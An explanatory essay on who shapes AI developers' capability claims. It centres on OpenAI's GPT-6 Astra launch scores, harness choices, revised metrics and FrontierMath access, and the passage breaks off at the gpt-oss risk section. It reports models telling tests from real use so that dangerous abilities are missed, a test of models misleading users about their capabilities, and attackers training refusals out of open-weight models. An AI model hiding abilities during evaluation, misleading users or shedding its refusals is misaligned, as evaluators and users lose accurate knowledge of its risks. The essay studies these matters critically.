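# How AI researchers influence what developers say their models can do

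## Who writes a capability claim, and who can change it

A capability claim is an AI developer's public statement about what one of its models can or cannot do. Examples include "Our model solves 80% of these programming problems" and "Our model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon". Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta make these claims in product announcements, technical reports, advertisements and social media posts. Businesses choose models partly based on them, journalists use them to report how fast the field is moving, and regulators consider them when judging whether a system is fit for release.

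Researchers run the tests behind capability claims, but other people often write the claims themselves. A researcher inside the company may supply a score and later see it announced in words they would never have used. An outside researcher may read the announcement, test the model and get a different result. How far either can change the company's wording depends on what they control, which varies a good deal between companies and kinds of claim.

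Most claims about ability rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses a common definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric, which together represent a task or a set of abilities. During the test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that sets its tools, memory and how much earlier text it can see. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the model's best performance, for instance by improving the harness or allowing more time and attempts.

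The results then appear in the launch post, a web page announcing the model, usually with a table of scores, and in the system card, a longer technical and safety report. The names vary somewhat. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is a short document on limitations and safety, and Google uses "technical report" for something closer to an academic paper. The system card is meant to back up the announcement but sometimes comes out later. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card, and that Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a week after describing it as "forthcoming".

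### From the test to the announcement

Much of what is public about this division of work comes from job advertisements. According to Anthropic's advertisement for the team, research engineers design and build the evaluations. A programme manager then connects them to the rest of the company. In Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Model Evaluations*, the duties include tracking which results are ready, which still need scores for older models, and which "meet the bar for marketing materials". The manager also enforces criteria for including an evaluation at launch, among them state-of-the-art performance and comparisons with competitors. If the first criterion means that the new model has to lead, it excludes the tests on which the model does badly before anyone starts writing, though every score left in the table can still be accurate. The same manager is responsible for making sure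 the statistics are honest, accurate and transparent.

Communications staff shape the words around the numbers. They develop the core messages for model launches and executives' statements, according to another advertisement by Anthropic. Dozens of researchers, however, contribute to the system card. Anthropic's *Research Operations, External Artifacts* describes an editor who turns their notes and plots into "clear, scientific, non-marketing prose", challenges explanations that don't make sense, and looks for discrepancies between the draft and what staff have said internally. A researcher at Anthropic therefore seems to have much more direct influence over the system card than over the launch post, which more people presumably read.

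OpenAI's arrangement looks similar, with more marketing roles visible. Product managers are involved early. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Core Models* describes a team that helps shape how the company builds, measures and launches its main models. Its *Product Marketing Lead, API Models & Research* describes a marketer who embeds with researchers to learn a model's abilities and limitations, leads its positioning, and works with communications, safety, policy and legal staff to keep technical claims accurate. Campaign managers shape the "launch narratives" with product and research staff, according to another OpenAI advertisement. For banks, hospitals and drug companies, the marketer in OpenAI's *Industry Product Marketing Manager* has to put model capabilities into sales language that is "simple, accurate, and defensible", coordinating claims and evidence with research and legal colleagues.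 The scores are handled separately. Research teams calculate them and pass them to a central team that publishes them, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Executives are involved last. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the link himself and called the launch post "really great".

A job advertisement describes the work an employer wants, which may differ from the work done in the last hours before a launch. These advertisements cover only two companies, and they don't show whose view prevails when a researcher finds a sentence too strong and a marketer disagrees.

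### Four parts of a claim

A capability claim can be divided into a number, the conditions of the test, a comparison and an interpretation. Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, launches a model with this sentence: "Larkspur 3 scores 82% on LeaseBench, against 71% for its closest rival, and reviews contracts like an experienced lawyer." LeaseBench, also invented, consists of 200 commercial leases, and the model has to find one named clause in each. The 82% is correct, because the model found 164 of the 200 clauses.

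Larkspur ran the benchmark five times and got 76%, 77%, 77%, 78% and 82%, an average of 78%. The launch post reports the best run, 82%. The benchmark is also fairly imprecise because it has only 200 tasks. If its leases are a random sample of leases in general, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about five and a half percentage points either way.

The 82% score also depended on Larkspur's harness, which let the model search each lease, check its answer and try again up to ten times. Customers get a cheaper version that reads the lease once and scores 64%. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a score depends on the exact version of the model, the time and computing power it may use, the harness, and the method of grading. Readers can't learn any of these from the 82% figure alone.

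The rival's 71% is accurate too. Larkspur copied it from the rival's launch post, which used a plain harness and a single attempt. The rival's model averages 83% in Larkspur's harness.

Finding a clause that has already been named is a small part of reviewing a contract. A lawyer also has to notice when a clause is missing. Social scientists would say that a test of clause-finding has a problem with construct validity, meaning that it may not measure what people take it to measure. This problem is common in AI. Branford and Kraft cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested or did not define it, and slightly under half gave no argument or evidence that they measured what they claimed to measure. Branford and Kraft describe a remedy from work by Wallach and colleagues, which is to write a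 precise definition for a stated purpose before building the test. Larkspur would therefore need to decide what "reviewing a contract" involves before collecting leases.

Larkspur could have written this from the same experiments, without correcting any figure: "Given ten attempts per lease, Larkspur 3 finds 78% of named clauses on average, and its closest rival finds 83%." Different people also tend to control different parts of a claim. Judging by the job advertisements, researchers have most say over the number and the conditions, programme managers and marketers help choose the comparison, and marketing and communications staff largely write the interpretation. A researcher may therefore check every score in the table without ever working on the part of the sentence that misleads.

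### Incentives to overstate and to understate

Topping a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, can win a company customers and help it hire engineers. Forlini notes that OpenAI would like to present the best models on the market ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027. Researchers who put their names to inflated results have to face colleagues who can test them, but concern for reputation doesn't reliably prevent exaggeration. Branford and Kraft point out that beating the previous best score also brings citations, prestige and institutional trust, so researchers and marketers may both want the same high score.

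For dangerous abilities, developers can have a commercial incentive to report low scores rather than high ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards cost money and can annoy customers, so it is convenient for a developer to find that its model lacks such an ability. That finding is also easy to produce, because weak elicitation lowers scores. A developer could in principle give its model ten attempts on a test it advertises and only one on a test for dangerous abilities. Low scores have also become harder to interpret because, according to the report, models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability.

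None of this proves that any company has played down a danger, and in the 2025 cases the companies did add the safeguards, when most such measures were voluntary. Still, the company's own staff know that they can either understate a danger or exaggerate it. OpenAI's *Research Communications Manager* requires the communications manager to present safety research without "overstating impact, or creating unnecessary alarm". Those instructions are sensible, but somebody still has to judge which alarm is unnecessary.

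### What researchers can use as leverage

Researchers' most basic leverage is control of results, because they run the tests. They can insist on reporting the number of attempts with the score, or decline to hand over a figure that is not ready. This leverage is limited inside a company, because the company owns the data and can ask someone else.

Researchers have more influence over a claim when it needs their approval. At British universities, scientists normally approve press releases about their work before the press office issues them. In AI companies, the company often approves its researchers' papers and posts instead, through publication review. Researchers can also apply milder pressure by withdrawing their names. If a scientist does this on a paper with four authors, people will ask why, but a missing name is easy to overlook on a system card with dozens of contributors.

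Outsiders can influence capability claims in other ways. Benchmark owners keep the hidden tasks and decide which scores to recognise, so a developer that wants an official result has to accept their rules. A researcher with a public following can publish a correction, and its influence depends on whether journalists and other scientists trust that researcher more than the company on that point.

As a last resort, a researcher can leave. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its framework for managing severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Robinson resigned in October 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company, sprinting between launches, was not achieving the level of care it needed. OpenAI replied that it pauses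 training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was widening its work with external evaluators, as Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reported, but did not link this change to the resignation. Robinson's former job gave the essay much of its weight, but leaving that job meant Robinson could no longer edit the next report.

### Evidence from health press releases

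The best evidence that readers and journalists pay attention to wording comes from health science, where a university press release serves roughly the same purpose as a launch post. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for three things that went further than the paper: advice to readers, causal claims drawn from correlations, and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with" cancer ranks well below "drinking wine increases" the risk of it.

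Between a third and two fifths of the relevant press releases made claims that went beyond the paper they described, and news coverage tended to match the release. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis on 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Type of exaggeration | Study | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
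|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Sumner and colleagues | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | Bratton and colleagues | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | Sumner and colleagues | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal claims | Bratton and colleagues | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Conclusions about humans | Sumner and colleagues | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Conclusions about humans | Bratton and colleagues | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The link held for causal claims and for conclusions about humans, but not for advice, perhaps because exaggerated advice was poorly defined. A press officer who added a warning not to eat too much chocolate, for example, counted as exaggerating. Neither study found that exaggerated releases got significantly more coverage. In 2011, 57% of releases with inflated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. But a Dutch study by Schat and colleagues, which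 Bratton and colleagues discuss, found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

These are correlations, and some papers may invite exaggeration from both press officers and journalists. The coders also took each paper as the baseline without judging whether it was itself overstated. Sumner and colleagues still hold scientists mostly responsible for the releases, because scientists help draft and approve them. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases were exaggerated, so they had not always used their right of approval to tone the releases down.

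Adams, Challenger and colleagues then ran an experiment, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). Nine British press offices sent in drafts of 312 releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups. For 64 releases they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. For 79 they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, and for 80 they suggested both. The remaining 89 were controls, for which they suggested only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could accept, edit or refuse the suggestions. The team then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which group each item's release was in.

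The effect was small when the researchers compared the groups as randomly assigned. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news items where the team had tried to adjust the wording and in 52% of the rest, a statistically significant difference. The differences for main claims (62% against 60%) and for statements about cause (15% against 10%) were not significant. It was hard to create a contrast between the groups because press offices accepted only 41% of the suggested headline changes on observational studies and 60% of those to the main claim, and many drafts were already cautious.

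The difference is much larger when the releases are sorted by what they finally contained. Headlines matched the evidence in 60% of news items after a well-matched release headline and in 32% after a poorly matched one. A statement about cause appeared in 20% of news items when the release had one and in under 1% when it did not. This comparison is not randomised, so careful press offices may differ from careless ones in other ways, but it is hard to see where else journalists would have found those caveats. The trial detected no loss of news coverage from caution, as 55% of releases made the news with or without the attempt to adjust their claims.

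Publicity about overstated claims in press releases may have helped reduce them. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found fewer overstated causal claims in releases after the 2014 study came out, although other changes in those years could account for the fall.

How much of this carries over to AI is uncertain. The wording of a launch post should matter more, because the post reaches customers directly as well as through journalists. But outside researchers can often test a released model within days, while few readers of a health story can rerun the study. The health researchers also counted news coverage, which is what a university press office wants. A developer wants customers, and these studies did not measure whether caveats put customers off.

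## The scores in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launch

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported in its launch post that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the benchmark, published the same score that day. It also published a score of 62.7% for the model, which OpenAI left out of the post. The scores differ because ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. It introduced the second after OpenAI's researchers publicly complained about the first.

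### How two settings tripled a score

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that solves a game in fewer actions scores higher. Anyone can play 25 of the games online, but ARC Prize keeps others hidden for official scoring.

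GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced, had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI, because Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026, they attributed much of the low score to the harness.

A model plays these games in a loop, in which the harness sends it the current grid and a history of the game. The model reasons privately, sometimes at length, and replies with an action and perhaps a short note. The harness carries out the action and sends the new grid. ARC Prize's harness discarded the private reasoning after every action. Suppose a model works out on its tenth move that a door opens only while the player stands on a blue tile. On its eleventh move, it can still see that it stepped on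 the tile and that the door opened, plus any note it wrote, but not the reasoning that connected them. Unless the note recorded the rule, the model has to work it out again.

The harness also used rolling truncation, deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. In a long game, the model could therefore lose the moves from which it had learned about the door.

Bigio and Sanders changed both settings. With "retained reasoning", the model gets its earlier private reasoning back at each turn. With "compaction", a summary replaces the conversation when it gets too long, so the model loses detail but keeps the main points from the whole game. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI's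 researchers estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

The comparison is quite clean because the model and the games stayed the same, but it used the public games, so it doesn't give Sol a new official score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those two scores came from different harnesses and different sets of games.

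François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of the complaint. According to The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offers to every user of its programming interface. Chollet saw "a potential parity issue" if each company's model ran with different settings, but would accept this if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. It was also unclear whether the earlier tests had been fair to OpenAI, because ARC Prize may have used an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

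OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its researchers made a strong case that a benchmark owner can check. They named the settings, measured the model with and without them, and showed that customers already had both settings.

### Two official results for Astra

Five weeks later, ARC Prize tested Astra on its hidden games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

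| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra's score depends heavily on reasoning effort in the Standard harness but barely at all in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The reason isn't obvious, because a model with reasoning switched off should have little private reasoning to retain. Compaction may matter more there. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level. On games that Astra solved at the same effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments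 of text that models read and write) with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

ARC Prize decided to keep both conditions because they serve different purposes. Someone who wants to compare models from several companies needs a common interface, and ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. A customer choosing a product will run the model with its developer's own features, so the Provider Adapter is closer to what that customer will get. Both reasons seem good. From now on, the benchmark's leaderboard will show both results, labeled.

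The scores are less precise than they look. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* specifies a single run for each result, with no averaging, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% means little. The same policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000. Every published run of Astra cost more than that, so either ARC Prize made an exception or the policy is out of date.

### What ARC Prize controls

ARC Prize's power comes mainly from its hidden games. In an earlier announcement of its verification programme, it explained that companies like to quote ARC scores at product launches and when raising money, but that the scores they calculate themselves differ in the tasks used, the prompts and much else. ARC Prize therefore recognises only scores it has measured on hidden tasks.

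To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send those tasks to the developer's servers. It requires the developer to agree not to keep the data but accepts that some tasks may leak anyway, so it calls the set "semi-private". It reserves another set, which very few people can access, for its own competition. It also compares scores on public and hidden tasks, looking for gaps that suggest developers have tuned their models to the test.

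AI labs give money to ARC Prize, and five of them sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3. Under the testing policy, sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and no say over methods or timing, and the foundation discloses its donors. Staff and board members with a stake in a lab must stay out of decisions about it. A panel of outside academics reviews the methods, but not each result. ARC Prize publishes its results for a new model no later than 30 days after the model's release, and a sponsor can't delay them. If a company manipulates a result, the foundation can remove the score, announce the removal and bar the company from future tests.

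These rules give developers good reason to cooperate, but they mostly govern the test and the leaderboard. The policy regulates little in a company's own announcement beyond the use of a "verified" badge, so OpenAI could publish a genuine score of 99.9% and choose what to print next to it.

### 99.9% against 7.8%

OpenAI wrote in the opening paragraph of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A table further down gives 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI explained that it ran the model in its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and that the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. All of this is accurate, but OpenAI did not tell readers that Sol's 7.8% came from a run without those changes, or that Astra scored 62.7% without them.

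The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives like-for-like scores of 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. ARC Prize measured both on hidden games with its Standard harness, so the main difference is the model. Astra's score is eight times Sol's, a gap of about 55 points. The gap in the launch table is 92 points, and the other 37 come from moving Astra, but not Sol, to the more helpful harness.

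A fair comparison in the Provider Adapter would require running Sol on the hidden games with the same settings. The closest published figure, 38.3% from July, is for the public games. OpenAI's researchers had therefore shown five weeks before the launch that 7.8% understated what Sol could do with its normal settings, but the company used that figure anyway. Opus 5's score is also a poor guide to its limits, because the model cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia, according to The Next Web.

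The advance is large on any of these comparisons, so OpenAI had little need to exaggerate it. News coverage still repeated the least fair comparison. On launch day, Fortune (2026) compared Astra's result with Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30%. The Next Web admitted making the same comparison in its launch story without mentioning the harness. One would expect this from the studies of health press releases, as most journalists had the launch post in front of them and few had time to read ARC Prize's page.

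ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, also supplied a quotation for the launch post, saying that Astra had beaten the foundation's human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize had set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize explained on its own site that the 96% came from the Provider Adapter, but the quotation did not mention the harness. A benchmark owner presumably has some bargaining power when a company asks for a favorable quotation, and could ask for both scores to appear beside it. It is not publicly known whether ARC Prize did so.

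### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At a press briefing on launch day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond the scores. He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes that remark at greater length. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler noted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

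ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its write-up of the results, it called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had warned that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do. According to The Next Web, co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking.

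Brockman's AGI claim was about more than ARC Prize's test. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era because of the 99.9% score, but Fortune reported that Brockman linked the declaration to computer use, meaning the model's ability to operate ordinary software. Brockman named no threshold that Astra had passed, and a benchmark owner can do little about a claim that doesn't depend on a benchmark. ARC Prize could only stop its own result from counting as proof, which it did on launch day.

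The launch post has a similar mismatch between words and numbers that is easier to check. Its first sentence introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Its table includes the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, on which Astra scores 61.2. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7, Opus 5 scores 63.1 and Claude Fable 5 scores 62.1. Sol, the model Astra was replacing, scores 60.9. OpenAI deserves some credit for including a row in which its new model comes fourth of six. It doesn't reconcile that row with its opening claim, although it could point to other tests on which Astra leads.

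### Five metrics that changed after publication

Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five metrics had changed within hours. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. New York time, withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. It gave Fortune three successive explanations for the withdrawal: a fault in its publishing software, an internet outage, and finally a reason that it could not disclose but that had nothing to do with the scores.

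The table compares the first archived version with the changed figures Forlini reported and with a copy of OpenAI's post from 5 September. FrontierMath tests research-level mathematics, Terminal-Bench tests work in a computer's command line, and HealthBench Professional uses medical questions from clinicians. The ExploitBench row refers to OpenAI's internal version of a hacking test, which uses recently found software flaws.

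| Score | First version, 3 September | Changed to | Copy of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (recent flaws), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
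| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

OpenAI also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score before publication, from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.9% in the public version. ARC Prize's table for the Provider Adapter includes both scores, 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI states in the launch post that it reports the best score at any effort, so somebody probably just replaced the maximum-effort result with the best one.

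OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. A spokesperson said the company had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. OpenAI said that Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench reflected a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. By 5 September the company had restored the 5.5% score and added a footnote attributing it to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and giving 11.5% as Sol's score when it hits fewer limits.

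The way OpenAI collects scores makes this confusion more likely. Each research team is responsible for its own metrics, so a team may know its own test thoroughly but never see its score next to the others. Forlini reported that scores for rival models usually come from published leaderboards. However, OpenAI's footnotes state that the company itself tested the Claude models on HealthBench Professional.

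Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, were more suspicious. Companies can rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improve, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". The two told Forlini that this can happen very quickly and that it is "better for their marketing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was not surprised by the updates, because test conditions are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. Chen wanted it to become the norm for companies to report what changed about a test whenever they revise a score.

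Four of the eight changes made Astra look better against other models, and the other four helped Sol or Anthropic's models, so the table doesn't really support The Next Web's view that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI. Of the three changes still in place on 5 September, one raised Astra by 0.2 points and two raised Anthropic's models by one to two points. The direction of the changes is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. It matters more that, for some of the busiest hours of the launch, readers saw a rival's mathematics score nearly ten points too low and Astra's hallucination rate at half its original value, with no note that either had changed.

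OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, opens with a dated change log. On 22 September, for instance, OpenAI recorded there that it had revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. OpenAI therefore already follows Chen's norm in its system card, where researchers appear to have more influence, and could easily extend it to its launch posts.

### How much a hallucination rate can move by chance

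The change in the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and back is the hardest to judge, partly because of the name. "Hallucination" usually means any false statement that a model presents as fact, but OpenAI's launch post describes a narrower test of how often the model misleads users about its own capabilities. The 4.2% seems to come from this test, because OpenAI writes that Astra makes such errors a third as often as Sol, and 4.2% is about a third of Sol's 12.2%. With the changed figures, 2% and 9.4%, Astra's rate would have been about a fifth of Sol's. Live Science reported that Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol on a test of knowledge.

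OpenAI attributed changes like this to ordinary variation between runs. Anyone who knew how many prompts the test contained could roughly check that explanation, but Reuel and Hardy looked for the number in the system card and did not find it.

The calculation uses the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance from the rate that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. For a test with n prompts and an error rate p, it is

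√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the test has 500 prompts. A rate of 4.2% means 21 errors, with a standard error of √(0.042 × 0.958/500), or about 0.9 percentage points. A rate of 2% means 10 errors, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9² + 0.6²), or about 1.1 points. The published rates differ by 2.2 points, or about 2 standard errors. If neither the model nor the test had changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. Such a gap is unusual for any one score, but it happens often enough in a launch post with dozens of scores.

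If the test has 5,000 prompts, the same rates mean 210 errors and 100 errors, and the standard error of the difference shrinks to about 0.35 points. The gap is then more than 6 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in a billion tries. In that case, something must have changed between the runs, such as the model version, the prompts or the grading method. OpenAI's explanation is fairly plausible with 500 prompts but practically impossible with 5,000 if the company means chance alone.

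The two runs may well not have been independent. If OpenAI used the same prompts both times, the model would tend to fail on the same hard ones, and a gap of 2.2 points would be harder to attribute to chance. The standard error also assumes that nobody picks which run to publish based on the results. If a model's true rate is 4.2% and a company runs a 500-prompt test five times, with fresh prompts each time, the lowest result will be about 3.2% on average. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose a run this way. Sol's rate fell by 2.8 points in the same revision, which suggests that a change to the test or the grading affected both models. Both rates later returned to exactly their old values, as they would if someone had restored the earlier figures.

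Readers can interpret the mathematics scores more precisely, because the benchmark's owner publishes the number of problems. The current version of FrontierMath's hardest tier has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI's percentages are consistent with scoring on the other 41, since 87.8% is 36 problems and 78% is 32. The drop of nearly ten points in Fable 5.1's score is therefore a difference of four problems. On a test this small, a score of 87.8% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a drop of nearly ten points between two independent tests would be unremarkable. Disclosure checklists such as STREAM, a reporting standard written by evaluation researchers, are meant to get details like these published.

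### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In January 2025, FrontierMath also became the subject of a dispute over who owned its problems and who could see them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had commissioned mathematicians to write hundreds of difficult, unpublished problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored slightly over 25%, while other leading models solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was involved.

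The full arrangement came out a month later because one of Epoch's contractors complained publicly on the forum LessWrong. In a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the contractor objected that contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict security rules without knowing who was paying for the work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments, writing that Epoch's contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3 and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

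Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. For that set, OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch had not done so consistently.

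Critics worried that OpenAI could have prepared its model for the test. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Several LessWrong commenters replied that a developer can still benefit by testing many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that the 25% score was legitimate but would not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test on problems that OpenAI had not seen. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). No evidence emerged at the time that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But Epoch had signed away sole possession of the hidden problems and the freedom to say who was paying,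 the two things that give ARC Prize its power.

Epoch AI afterwards promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work. It later acknowledged that OpenAI's privileged access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath scores of OpenAI's models. For future benchmarks, it committed to keeping ownership and giving AI companies equitable access, for example by letting any of them use a benchmark for a fee. It now lists its industry funders, and in 2026 the list on its fundraising page included an audit for OpenAI of FrontierMath's data.

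Epoch AI also reports its own tests in much more detail than a launch post does. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 19% on 48 problems, with a standard error of 6 points, which matches the formula above. The page has a dated log of corrected problems and adjusted scores. It also lists reasons OpenAI's results might differ from Epoch's, including a more powerful harness, more computing power and a different selection of problems. When xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement.

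In June 2026, Epoch announced that 42% of FrontierMath's problems had contained errors. It corrected 135 of them, removed 12, and published the new version of the benchmark alongside the old one.

The promises about ownership came too late to cover FrontierMath. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, which Epoch states near the top of the benchmark's page. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the first benchmark OpenAI mentions in the Astra launch post, where it reports a score of 98%. OpenAI also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch on the "end of one era, start of another", but doesn't say in any of the post's 17 footnotes who paid for the test.

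## Outside reviewers and the gpt-oss risk claims

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss. It claimed that the larger one stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold even after OpenAI staff had deliberately trained it to be more dangerous. The developer hopes for a low result on a test like this, unlike on a puzzle test. OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method before the release. They got OpenAI to change several experiments, but the company would not tell one of them, METR, exactly where the threshold was.

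### Training a model to be dangerous

The gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, run them on their own computers and train them further. After releasing them, OpenAI could not add safeguards or take them back. Testing only the released version would miss much of the risk, because that version refuses many dangerous requests and an attacker can train the refusals away.

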